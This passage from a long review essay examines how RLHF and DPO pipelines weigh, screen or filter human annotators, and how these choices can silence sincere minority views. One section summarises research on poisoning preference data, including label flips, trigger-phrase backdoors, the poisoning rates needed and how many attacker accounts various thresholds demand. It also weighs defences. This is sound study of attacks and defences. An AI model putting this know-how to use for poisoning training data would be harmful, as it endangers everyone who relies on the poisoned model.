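The differences may also come from how NVIDIA collected the ratings. Three people rated each response, and two more rated it only if the first three disagreed strongly. If the positions follow the order of recruitment, the fourth and fifth contain labels only for contested responses. Huang and colleagues find that the first three positions resemble one another, with higher and less variable scores, while the fourth and fifth show larger gaps between the two responses. They take such differences as evidence that the positions carry useful information about annotation quality, but the differences may instead reflect which responses were controversial.

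RGPO still improved most results on HelpSteer2, where scores are not tied to individuals, so the method can evidently help without identifying unreliable people. This makes it more likely that part of the MultiPref gain also comes from something else, such as dropping contested comparisons.

### Votes that count for the other side

*RE-PO* does not reduce the votes to one winner. It keeps each vote and estimates the probability $w$ that the vote is correct. If the model in training gives the annotator's choice a probability $p$, and the annotator's current reliability is $\eta$, then

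$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

The loss treats the vote as support for the annotator's choice with weight $w$ and for the other response with weight $1-w$. Suppose the model has learned the majority's view and gives a dissenter's choice a probability of 0.1. If the dissenter's reliability is 0.95, $w$ is 0.68 and the vote still mostly supports that choice. If it is 0.77, $w$ falls to 0.27 and the vote trains the model mainly towards the response the dissenter rejected.

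Reversing a preference label is sometimes desirable. In one example, the prompt is a request for only the number of a topic category. The dataset's preferred response gives the right number but then continues with unrelated problems, some of them answered wrongly. *RE-PO* gives this label a 0.037 probability of being correct and in effect reverses it.

On MultiPref, *RE-PO* raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%, and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. The paper also proves that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's probabilities match the true preferences. In the accompanying experiment, the researchers treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added noise to copies of the data. The estimates followed the noise closely. But the experiment included no group whose preferences consistently differed from GPT-4o's, and for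 such a group "true reliability" would just mean agreement with GPT-4o.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a more recent example of this approach, gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Below 0.5, the method reverses the annotator's reported preference, and the reversal is complete at 0.

*RA-DPO* (2026) applies DPO to deciding whether a text is sexist, a task where values clearly matter. The majority's label is the chosen answer, and the opposite label is the rejected one. Examples on which at least five sixths of the annotators agreed appear twice in the training data, and the others appear once. Training therefore gives more weight to the least disputed examples, and the model learns only the majority's answer on the disputed ones.

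### Screening annotators before they label

A developer can lose minority preferences before fitting any model, by choosing annotators who agree with the developer. People who fail a hiring test cast no votes, so reanalysing the data later cannot recover their preferences.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, describes how the annotation company Scale estimated workers' reliability. Scale mixed benchmark items into the ordinary work, kept a running estimate of each worker's performance on them, and discarded data from low-quality workers.

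For InstructGPT, OpenAI selected people before they started. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists four criteria:

- agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive, a category that included political and judgemental content
- agreement with the researchers' rankings of responses
- the quality of the applicant's own answers to sensitive prompts
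- the topics and cultural groups for which applicants felt able to recognise sensitive speech

The first two criteria had a soft cutoff of 75%, and the third required a score of about 6 out of 7. The fourth aimed to widen the team's range. The third mostly tests skill, while the first two combine skill with opinion, since an applicant can miss a slur through inattention or sincerely find a political remark harmless.

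Such a cutoff can reject a careful minority applicant and pass a more error-prone majority applicant. In the earlier example, if the researcher shares the majority's values and everyone makes mistakes 5% of the time, a majority applicant agrees with the researcher on 90.5% of test items. A minority applicant agrees on a fraction $0.905-0.81d$ of them, where $d$ is the share of divisive items in the test. This fraction falls below 75% once $d$ exceeds 19%, which could easily happen in a test made of sensitive content. A majority applicant who makes mistakes 20% of the time agrees with the researcher on 77% of the items and passes.

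Meta separated skill from opinion more clearly when selecting annotators for *Llama 2* (2023). One 50-minute test covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and another had applicants write responses. The other two tests measured agreement with Meta. Applicants had to match the company's criteria on 80% of the answers in one test, which included sensitive topics, and share the team's preferences on more than 26 questions in the other. By the formula above, a careful minority applicant falls below 80% once 13% of the items are divisive.

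For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgements, 70 crowdworkers labelled responses. The researchers inspected part of each batch and accepted the batch only if agreement in that part reached 90%. The crowdworkers and researchers at first disagreed about topics such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers attributed this to overly simple criteria for harm, and agreement rose by about 15% after they revised the criteria. Clearer criteria can resolve misunderstandings without excluding annotators, but they may also teach annotators to give the researchers' opinion instead of their own.

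For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic chose crowdworkers for the quality and variety of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by agreement. Its researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor. The data were still good enough to train an assistant, but Anthropic had no data from more strictly selected crowdworkers to compare them with.

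OpenAI found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not help. On one set of summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The researchers themselves would have trouble meeting a 75% agreement cutoff on a task like that.

HelpSteer2 excluded about half of its annotations after labelling. For each response, NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most out of up to five. Its supplier also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, NVIDIA dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining ratings were too far apart. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can reflect individual preferences and not just misunderstandings.

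In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness, measured by a weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. Clearer guidelines contributed, but so did selecting for agreement. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three will always give the same answer, so keeping the three that agree most makes the labels look unanimous. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, but it still raises agreement even if no one labels more carefully.

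A reward model based on Llama 3 70B and trained on the filtered data scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses. The same base model scored 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's much larger dataset. The result shows that a heavily filtered dataset can work well. It does not show that the filtering was the reason, because the datasets also differ in their responses and in how people rated them, and Wang and colleagues did not train on the excluded annotations.

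Recent disclosures are much less detailed. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5. Most of their information about hiring and screening annotators comes from the papers of 2022 and 2023. OpenAI has published nothing on the subject since GPT-4, and Alibaba's reports on Qwen do not cover it. For Claude 3 and 4, Anthropic says that outside platforms engage and manage the workers, but does not describe how the platforms select them.

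Smaller projects still publish some details about their annotators. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, reports that annotators completed a recruitment task and received individual feedback. Only annotators affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute, worked on controversial, toxic or adversarial prompts, after extra training in ethics and safety. This protects other annotators from unpleasant material, but it also leaves the topics on which values differ most to people from a single institution.

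Companies may also depend less on human votes than they did in 2022. Chalkidis quotes Meta's report on Llama 3, which states that most of its training data is model-generated. Outsiders can't tell from the published documents whether the large companies still select annotators by agreement, or how much influence their annotators now have.

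## Poisoning experiments and what filtering protects against

Developers have a good security reason to screen annotators strictly, because a few liars can do more damage than many careless people. Companies often outsource annotation to people they know little about. A poisoned model can harm anyone who uses it, including the minority whose votes a lenient collector wanted to protect. People removed by a filter can still complain or answer a survey, but poisoning may go unnoticed until the model does harm. By the earlier proof, a collector who keeps every label that could be sincere also accepts every attack that imitates sincere labels. If poisoning takes few labels and does serious harm, strict screening may be justified even though it loses some sincere votes.

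### How many false labels change a model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and reversed some of the labels, either at random or on selected comparisons. The table gives RewardBench scores for a model based on Llama 3.2 1B.

| Labels reversed | Safety, selected | Safety, random | Chat, selected | Chat, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
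| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 83.1 | 93.2 | 89.1 | 91.9 |
| 1% | 79.7 | 91.9 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| 2.5% | 78.1 | 92.0 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| 5% | 71.8 | 92.8 | 91.3 | 84.1 |

Shi and colleagues reversed about 510 selected labels (0.5%), which raised the share of safety comparisons that their reward model got wrong from 8% to 17%. A developer who tested only ordinary chat would have missed this. With the same share of false labels, the error rate of a model three times the size rose from 5.1% to 13.1%. Random reversals had no clear effect on safety, even at 5% of labels, the share expected if a tenth of the labels were chosen by coin toss. The study tested only reward models, so it did not measure how a language model trained with their scores would behave.

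In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested poisoning on three language models, each with seven billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO on 42,537 comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Their main attack was a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a particular phrase appears in the prompt. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 scored 3.42 when the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons (about 212), chosen for their effect. With randomly chosen comparisons, reaching that score took 4%. Earlier work also reported about 4% for RLHF with a separate reward model.

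The 0.5% figure depends on the model and the length of training. After two passes, Llama 2 scored 2.09 with selected comparisons and 1.99 with random ones, so the selection made almost no difference. For Mistral, 0.5% had a much weaker effect than 1%. Attacks without a trigger phrase needed far more data. Reversing 25% of the labels, selected for effect, did about as much harm as reversing 50% at random.

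These percentages are not minimums. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a method that can turn one poisoned dataset into another that produces the same reward function with fewer false labels.

However, both experiments assume an attacker who can reverse any label in the dataset, while annotators can change only the labels on their own comparisons. A group that labels a fifth of the comparisons would see only a fifth of the most damaging 0.5%, or 0.1% of the dataset. At 0.1%, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that reversing selected comparisons did no more harm than reversing random ones. The group could also reverse its other labels, but each would do less damage. If five random people label each comparison and the majority decides, the group would hold the majority on only about 6% of comparisons.

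A backdoor also requires control over the prompts. Workers who only compare responses don't have this control, but those who write their own prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, might have it.

The experiments are therefore a better model of someone who can edit the finished dataset than of a dishonest annotator. Filtering annotators would not stop such an editor, who could spread the changes across everyone's labels. Changing 0.5% of each person's labels would lower a majority member's reliability score only from 0.950 to about 0.946.

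### Attacks that need a lot of data

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a lower bound on the number of labels an attacker must reverse to make DPO produce a chosen model. They assume a log-linear model, in which the score of each response is a weighted sum of fixed features. At the attacker's target, the honest labels pull the model away with a total force of $\|g^\dagger\|$, the length of the loss gradient there. Reversing one label changes this force by at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is the DPO setting introduced earlier. The attacker therefore needs at least

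$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

reversals. Doubling the dataset with similar comparisons roughly doubles the force, so the bound is in effect a minimum share of the labels. If the honest labels pull with an average force of $0.1\beta$ per comparison, the attacker has to reverse at least 5% of them. The force is usually smaller for targets close to what the model would have learned anyway. This fits the experiments, in which narrow backdoors needed much less data than a general change in behaviour.

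An attacker might instead add new comparisons. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives upper bounds, numbers of additions that are enough for the attack, which grow in proportion to the original dataset. Its lower bound for DPO subtracts the size of the original dataset, so it is uninformative when that dataset is large, as Nika and colleagues acknowledge. The results therefore don't establish that a large dataset protects against added comparisons, although Yang and colleagues cite them as showing that the number needed grows in proportion to the dataset. They do show that, for a given dataset, the minimum number of additions needed to attack DPO rises as the target moves further from the model before training.

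### Treating false labels as outliers

Some defences need no annotator scores because they act on individual labels. One is R³M, which Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, base on the assumption that false labels are rare outliers. R³M gives each label $i$ its own correction $\delta_i$, which is zero for most labels:

$$P(\text{chosen response wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l+\delta_i)}}.$$

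Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. A positive correction can account for a strange label without changing the rewards. To keep the model from explaining every label this way, training adds an ℓ1 penalty, $\lambda|\delta_i|$, which makes a correction worthwhile only for labels that fit badly. The best correction is

$$\delta_i=\max\{\ln(1/\lambda-1)-(r_w-r_l),\,0\}.$$

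Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model, without the correction, gives to the annotator's choice. The formula flags a label when $p$ is below $1-\lambda$. An unflagged label influences the rewards with strength $1-p$, so less probable labels have more influence. A flagged label has strength $\lambda$, however improbable it is. R³M therefore limits the influence of outliers without removing them.

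This limit also applies to a sincere minority. In the 80/20 example, ignoring slips, ordinary training on every vote gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.80 on divisive items. R³M raises it to 0.875 with $\lambda=0.5$ and leaves it at 0.80 with $\lambda=0.9$. Log-odds reliability weights raise it to about 0.91. R³M keeps the dissenters' votes on other comparisons at full weight because it does not record who gave which label.

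The accompanying theorem bounds the error in the learned rewards by a constant times $(s+m)/n$, where $s$ is the number of outliers, $m$ the number of possible prompt–response pairs and $n$ the number of labels. The error approaches zero as the dataset grows only if outliers make up a shrinking share of the labels. An honest minority does not meet that condition. In the example, its dissents on divisive items make up 4% of all labels however many people take part.

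The theorem also does not show that the corrections help. It uses a penalty equivalent to $\lambda=1$ in the formula above, and at that value R³M never flags a label, so the guarantee applies equally to ordinary training.

To test R³M, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on human preferences and had Claude 3 compare its responses with those of the starting model. Adding R³M to DPO raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. With 800 test prompts per task, part of these gains could be due to chance. Filtering out the labels to which a first model assigned low confidence did about as well on summaries (62.6%) but worse on dialogue (55.1%), and it took twice as much training.

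In simulated robot tasks, R³M reduced the damage from false labels but did not prevent it. When a quarter of the labels were false in the most harmful of three patterns, ordinary training achieved 8–21% of the return possible with the true reward, and R³M achieved 16–26%.

R³M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that the datasets contain noisy preferences, and found that Claude 3 agreed less often with the flagged labels. But a label that a language model disagrees with may still be sincere. Even OpenAI's researchers often disagreed about summaries, so some of the flagged labels may reflect ordinary differences of taste. Bukharin and colleagues list personal bias among the causes of incorrect labels, so a sincere minority view would probably count as an error.

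### Removing the most influential comparisons

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence for developers who can assume that at most $K$ labels were reversed. In a log-linear model, reversing a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, so a developer can calculate before training how much damage reversing each comparison could do. One version of the defence, Trim-K, removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest potential damage, without trying to identify false labels. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

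For any set of up to $K$ reversals, the paper bounds the distance between the gradient under this defence and the gradient of ordinary DPO on clean labels. Let $N$ be the number of comparisons, $T$ the total potential damage of the $K$ comparisons removed, and $\delta$ the largest potential damage among those that remain. The bound for Trim-K is

$$\frac{T+K\delta}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

The left-hand term accounts for honest labels that the defence discards, and the right-hand term accounts for reversals it misses. If training also stays within a bounded region, the final model stays close to the one clean labels would have produced.

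But $K$ reversals can shift the gradient of ordinary, undefended DPO by at most $T/N$, which is less than this bound. The bound therefore does not prove that trimming is better than doing nothing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their stability guarantee does not rank the methods.

The paper tests the defence on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with 30% of the labels reversed, which it describes as a severe stress test. It measures how far the trained model diverges from one trained on clean labels, with zero meaning no difference. When the attack concentrated on the comparisons that Trim-K removes, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064.

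The gains were much smaller against the targeted attack from their earlier paper. With a penalty that kept every model close to its starting point, the divergence was 0.130 without trimming, 0.118 with Trim-K and 0.123 with the softer version. When the attacker reversed less than about 20% of the labels, the loss of information caused by the defence could outweigh its protection. The most worrying poisoning results involve rates below that level, from 0.5% to 5%. The developer also has to guess $K$. Guessing too low voids the guarantee, and guessing too high discards more honest data.

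Trim-K affects sincere dissent differently than R³M does. Its calculation of potential damage ignores which response the annotator preferred, so it treats both sides of a divisive item alike. The minority keeps its share of the votes on every remaining comparison. However, the two responses to a divisive prompt may differ greatly, such as a refusal and a full answer. Trim-K might remove many such comparisons, and the minority could then lose whole topics because the model would learn from neither side.

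*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* also uses no annotator scores. To allow for corrupted data, it estimates the reward model with margins of error and then trains pessimistically.

In 2025 Haider and colleagues proposed COBRA, a framework that bases rewards on consensus among groups of annotators. How the consensus treats a minority depends on who is in each group. If a collector forms random groups of five in the 80/20 example, most groups will side with the majority on a divisive item. Grouping people with similar values could preserve the minority's answer, but attackers could try to fill one of the groups.

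No published experiment seems to have tested a defence on a crowd that contains both attackers and an honest minority. Attack studies usually treat every original label as clean, so they count damage to the majority's and the minority's preferences together. An experiment on a mixed crowd would have to measure separately how well the trained model predicts the majority's and the honest minority's choices, with and without the defence.

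### Whom a threshold removes first

In the 80/20 example, an annotator who shares the majority's values but deliberately reverses a share $x$ of the labels gets a reliability score of $0.95-0.9x$. The same formula gives the score of a minority annotator who sincerely disagrees with the majority on a share $x$ of the labels.

| Threshold | Reverses every label (0.05) | Clicks at random (0.50) | Honest minority (0.77) | Reverses 5% of labels (0.905) |
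|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 0.6 | Removed | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| 0.8 | Removed | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| 0.92 | Removed | Removed | Removed | Mostly removed |

The filter removes crude attackers first, then the minority, well before it removes the narrow attacker. Even the result in the last row depends on accurate scores. With 184 labels per person, the average in MultiPref, a threshold of 0.92 removes about three quarters of the narrow attackers, 4% of the careful majority members and nearly all of the minority.

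Reliability weighting has the same weakness. In the Dawid–Skene model, on which Huang and colleagues base RGPO, a narrow attacker's vote has a weight of 2.25. Three such votes outweigh two majority votes by 6.76 to 5.89, but three minority votes do not.

A threshold still makes attacks harder, because each attacker can reverse fewer labels without being removed. Suppose 1,000 people each label the same number of comparisons, the developer trains on all the votes that remain after filtering, and an attacker wants to reverse 0.5% of them.

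| Threshold | Largest share of labels an attacker can reverse | Accounts needed | Honest minority of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5 | Kept |
| 0.6 | 39% | 13 | Kept |
| 0.8 | 17% | 24 | Removed |
| 0.9 | 6% | 72 | Removed |

Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 forces the attacker to control 11 more accounts, but it also removes 200 honest people. Removing this minority leaves fewer honest votes to compete with, so the attacker needs fewer extra accounts than they otherwise would.

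These numbers justify a low threshold against people who click at random or reverse most of their labels. Such a threshold also helps against broad attacks. To reverse 25% of all votes while staying above 0.6, an attacker would need 643 of the 1,000 accounts. Those accounts would be the majority, so the model would no longer use honest labels as its standard.

Even the low threshold does harm, because it also removes a minority that dissents on half the comparisons. Golden questions avoid this side effect, so a collector who has good ones gains little from also filtering on agreement.

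A high threshold makes most sense for comparisons with verifiable answers, such as medication dosages. Few of these are divisive, so careful people of all views score close to 0.95 and the filter does little harm to the minority. On questions of value, the same threshold removes people with minority views, while a patient attacker can avoid removal by staying below the limit on reversals.

### Caps, identity checks and audits

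A collector can also limit how many comparisons each account labels. In a dataset the size of the one Pathmanathan and colleagues used, poisoning 0.5% means corrupting about 213 comparisons. If no account may label more than 50, an attacker needs at least five accounts to do this, or 11 if a threshold of 0.6 is also in force. The cap applies equally to everyone, whatever their opinions. But the collector would have to recruit and train at least 851 people to label each comparison once, and could make less use of its best annotators.

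A cap does little if one person can open 11 accounts, so it needs identity checks. The checks don't use the labels, so they cannot flag annotators as dishonest for having unusual values. They may still discourage people who want to express unpopular views anonymously. Like strategyproof training, they also don't stop an attacker from paying 11 real people.

Because audits look for suspicious comparisons rather than suspicious people, they can also find changes made after annotation. Shi and colleagues ranked the comparisons in their original datasets by how much stronger the signs of safety were in the chosen response than in the rejected one. Removing the lowest-ranked 4% raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, compared with 93.0 when they removed 4% at random. Removing 6% to 10% gave smaller gains, which they attribute to the loss of rare boundary cases. The improvement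 is modest, given that reversing 0.5% of labels at random also raised the score by almost a point. They did not test whether the ranking finds labels that an attacker has reversed.

Automatic removal could also harm a minority. People who sincerely object to refusals would more often choose the response that looks less safe, so their labels would be among the first removed. Human review is slower but can avoid this, because reviewers can correct a label that favours a factually wrong response and leave one that merely expresses an unpopular preference. Reviewing four per cent of the 102,000 comparisons, about 4,100, would take one person 68 hours at a minute each. Reviewers will still accept false labels that look like sincere preferences, but they don't have to discard anyone's other votes.

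## Models that allow more than one correct answer

Pluralist models represent several valid answers for an item or several sets of preferences. NUTMEG, for example, has a separate truth for each group. But accommodating minorities also accommodates attackers who resemble a minority, so it matters what a small coordinated group could do with each model.

### Schools of thought

Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, measure reliability by how many people share a worker's answers, whether or not those answers are the most common ones. For each task, their model groups similar answers into clusters, which they call schools of thought. Workers who are usually in large clusters count as reliable, and tasks whose answers form a few tight clusters count as clear. If $n_{ik}$ is the size of the cluster that contains worker $i$'s answer to task $k$, the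 model assumes

$$n_{ik}\approx\lambda_i\,\mu_k,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the worker's reliability and $\mu_k$ the task's clarity. This is a rank-one factorisation, which approximates a whole table by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. The best-fitting column and row come from the table's leading singular vectors.

The model does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance. It uses the distance between two workers' answers to calculate the probability that they belong to the same cluster. Adding up these probabilities for one worker gives the expected size of that worker's cluster.

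Tian and Zhu gave nine tasks to 402 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In five tasks, workers saw 12 pictures and picked either those that showed a certain object or the six most beautiful. In the other four, they counted objects. The five workers the model rated most reliable gave average counts of 65, 5, 8 and 26. The correct counts were 65, 5, 8 and 27, and the averages for all workers were 53.7, 5.0, 9.9 and 22.9.

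There is good evidence that the scores identify careful people on tasks with a right answer. But one counting task used a picture containing 65 drawings shaped like people, and some workers answered that it contained no humans, which is a defensible reading. The model always ranked them below the workers who answered 65, because fewer people agreed with them.

To calculate this penalty for the 80/20 example, suppose 100 workers answer every task, nobody makes a mistake and the model recovers the clusters perfectly. All 100 then form one cluster on shared tasks and split into clusters of 80 and 20 on divisive tasks. The table compares a minority member's reliability with their log-odds vote weight from the earlier example, each as a fraction of a majority member's.

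| Share of divisive tasks | Schools of thought | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −1 |

The model penalizes minority annotators much less than a latent-truth model does, and it never counts a vote as support for the opposite side. But it still gives careful annotators lower scores for belonging to a small group.

Tian and Zhu's model separates a minority from spammers well if each task has many possible answers. A task with twelve yes-or-no choices has 4,096 possible answers, so someone who clicks at random will usually be alone in a cluster, while each member of a 20-person minority is grouped with 19 others. With a single comparison between two responses, a random clicker always joins one of two clusters and gets about half of a majority member's reliability. Tian and Zhu suggest combining several questions into one task to avoid this,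 but doing so can lower the estimated reliability of minority members. If each task combines ten comparisons and a fifth of all comparisons are divisive, about 89% of tasks contain at least one divisive comparison. If the clustering separates the groups on all of those tasks, a minority member's relative reliability falls from 0.91 to 0.38.

Attackers who copy one another do well under this model. In the tasks about beauty, almost every worker gave a different answer, so 20 accounts that submitted the same six pictures would probably have formed the largest school. Tian and Zhu acknowledge that their assumptions can fail if all the workers collude, but on matters of taste, collusion by a small fraction of them would be enough.

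### Partly subjective ratings

*Probabilistic Modeling for Crowdsourcing Partially-Subjective Ratings* (Nguyen, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that allows for people disagreeing more about some items than about others. The model uses known features of an item to predict both its average rating and the spread of honest ratings around that average. It penalises an unusual rating less when the predicted spread is wide.

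A reliable rating of item $i$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. An unreliable one comes from a normal distribution around 3, the middle of the five-point scale, with variance $s$. If $\theta_j$ is the share of worker $j$'s ratings that are reliable, the probability that a rating $L$ is reliable is

$$\frac{\theta_j\,N(L;\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)}{\theta_j\,N(L;\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)+(1-\theta_j)\,N(L;3,s)}.$$

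Suppose $\theta_j$ is 0.8, $s$ is 1, and someone gives a 2 to an item with an average of 4. The rating has a 0.4% chance of being reliable if the expected standard deviation is 0.5, and a 64% chance if it is 1.5.

The data were 24,132 ratings by 3,241 workers, who watched videos of phone apps running on different hardware and rated how satisfied they would be with the performance. Since nobody knew which workers were unreliable, Nguyen and colleagues simulated unreliable ones. They asked ten people to invent ratings without watching a video, then replaced most of the ratings of a tenth of the workers with ratings drawn from the invented ones. Their main model identified the simulated workers better than a ranking by average distance from the mean, but a Bayesian version was sometimes worse than that ranking.

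The model helps dissenters on items where opinions spread around a middle value. It is less suited to two opposing camps, because it assumes ratings have a single peak. If 80% of people give an item a 5 and 20% give it a 1, the mean is 4.2 and the standard deviation is 1.6. With the same $\theta_j$ and $s$ as before, the majority's ratings have a 94% chance of being reliable and the minority's have a 71% chance.

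Nguyen and colleagues did not model deliberate attacks. Attackers could give extreme ratings to every item with a certain feature. The model would then predict more disagreement about such items and treat the attackers' ratings as weaker evidence of unreliability.

### Letting the developer choose a jury

A developer can predict what each annotator would say and then decide whose opinions count, instead of scoring the annotators. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built such a system in *Jury Learning* to detect toxic online comments. A neural network learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. Xu and Jurgens describe the network as combining representations of the comment, the annotator and the annotator's demographic group.

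The developer then assigns the seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men. Some seats can also go to named individuals. For each comment, the system repeatedly fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit the description. It averages each jury's predicted labels and reports the median of these averages. The developer can use different juries for different subjects and see the smallest change in a jury's composition that would reverse a decision.

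Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found among the annotators of a large toxicity dataset. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, against 1.05 for a model trained on combined labels. The system also predicted the combined labels with less error (0.27 against 0.41), so keeping the annotators separate did not reduce accuracy.

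The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury matters. Whether the new decisions were better depends on who ought to decide. In Coyne's terms, jury learning makes the developer state whose authority the labels carry. It does not by itself protect a minority, because a jury with the same 80/20 split as the annotators would still side with the majority on most divisive comments. A minority gains only if the developer knows about it and gives it enough seats, but people who share an unusual moral view may have no recorded characteristic in common.

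Reserving seats for a group also gives attackers a reason to pretend they belong to it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 annotators, of whom 30 belong to a small group and ten are attackers who falsely claim to. If the developer gives this group six of twelve seats, the attackers fill an average of 1.5 seats, which raises their share of the votes from 1% to 12.5%. The developer can exclude individual jurors based on how they vote, but that brings back the problem of telling attackers from sincere dissenters.

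### Optimising for the worst-off group

A developer who trains a language model for everyone needs some rule for combining the groups' preferences. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose maximising the reward of whichever group is worst off. Their method has four steps:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The method assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives that person's choices the highest probability.
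3. It retrains each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, then repeats both steps until the assignments settle.
4. During training, it repeatedly calculates each group's average reward and adjusts the language model towards the group with the lowest one.

In symbols, the method looks for the language model $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_\pi\,\min_u\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

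where $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$. The last term keeps the language model close to its starting point.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward model cannot serve every group fully. A model fitted to everyone's choices learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. Each group's loss has a lower bound that rises as its preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data falls. The theorem supports using several reward models, but it does not show that the worst-off group should determine how to combine them.

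In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% for short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The model could satisfy both groups at once, like the hopping robot that learned to move fast and jump high, so the experiment does not show what happens when the groups' preferences are incompatible.

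A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups with different preferences, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. When the two groups in one pair were equal in size, a single reward model predicted group A's preferences with 67% accuracy and group B's with 70%. When group A was ten times as large, accuracy rose to 72% for A but fell to 42% for B, below the 50% expected from guessing.

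The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to those of the original Tulu2-7B, as percentages for group A and group B.

| Pair | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, A ten times as large | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 | 57.5 and 60.0 |
| 2 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 |
| 3 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |

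With unequal groups, training on one reward model left group B worse off than no training. MaxMin-RLHF did much better, but according to the description of the experiment, it learned its reward models from groups of equal size. The fairer comparison is therefore with the equal-groups column, where the gain for group B is 2 to 8 percentage points. With 50 test prompts, gains of that size could be due to chance.

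The method assigned every simulated annotator to the right group by the fourth round. But GPT-4 simulated them from written descriptions of what each group wanted, so they were probably more uniform than real people. The experiment also did not test whether the method can find a small minority.

The rule protects minorities because it ignores group size. Suppose the majority and the minority prefer incompatible answers to a prompt, and each group gets a reward of 1 for its own answer and 0 for the other. If the model gives the majority's answer with probability $q$, the majority's reward is $q$ and the minority's is $1-q$. In an 80/20 crowd, the average reward is highest at $q=1$. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the starting point, the worst-off group's reward is highest at $q=0.5$.

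A group of 2% would also get its answer half the time, and so would attackers. If ten of 1,000 accounts got their own reward model, they would have as much influence on this prompt as the other 990. Fixing the number of groups makes this harder, but if the developer expects two groups and the crowd contains a majority, an honest minority and some attackers, the attackers may share the minority's reward model and distort it.

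Identifying the worst-off group is also hard, because people's choices reveal only the differences between the scores they would give to responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged but makes that group look better off. The developer has to choose a common scale for the groups' scores, and this choice affects whom the method helps.

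*MPO* (2025) criticises MaxMin-RLHF because balancing competing objectives can make training unstable, and because training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. The paper proposes mixing preferences by post-processing instead, which takes less. Reducing the computation does not settle how much influence a newly formed group should have.

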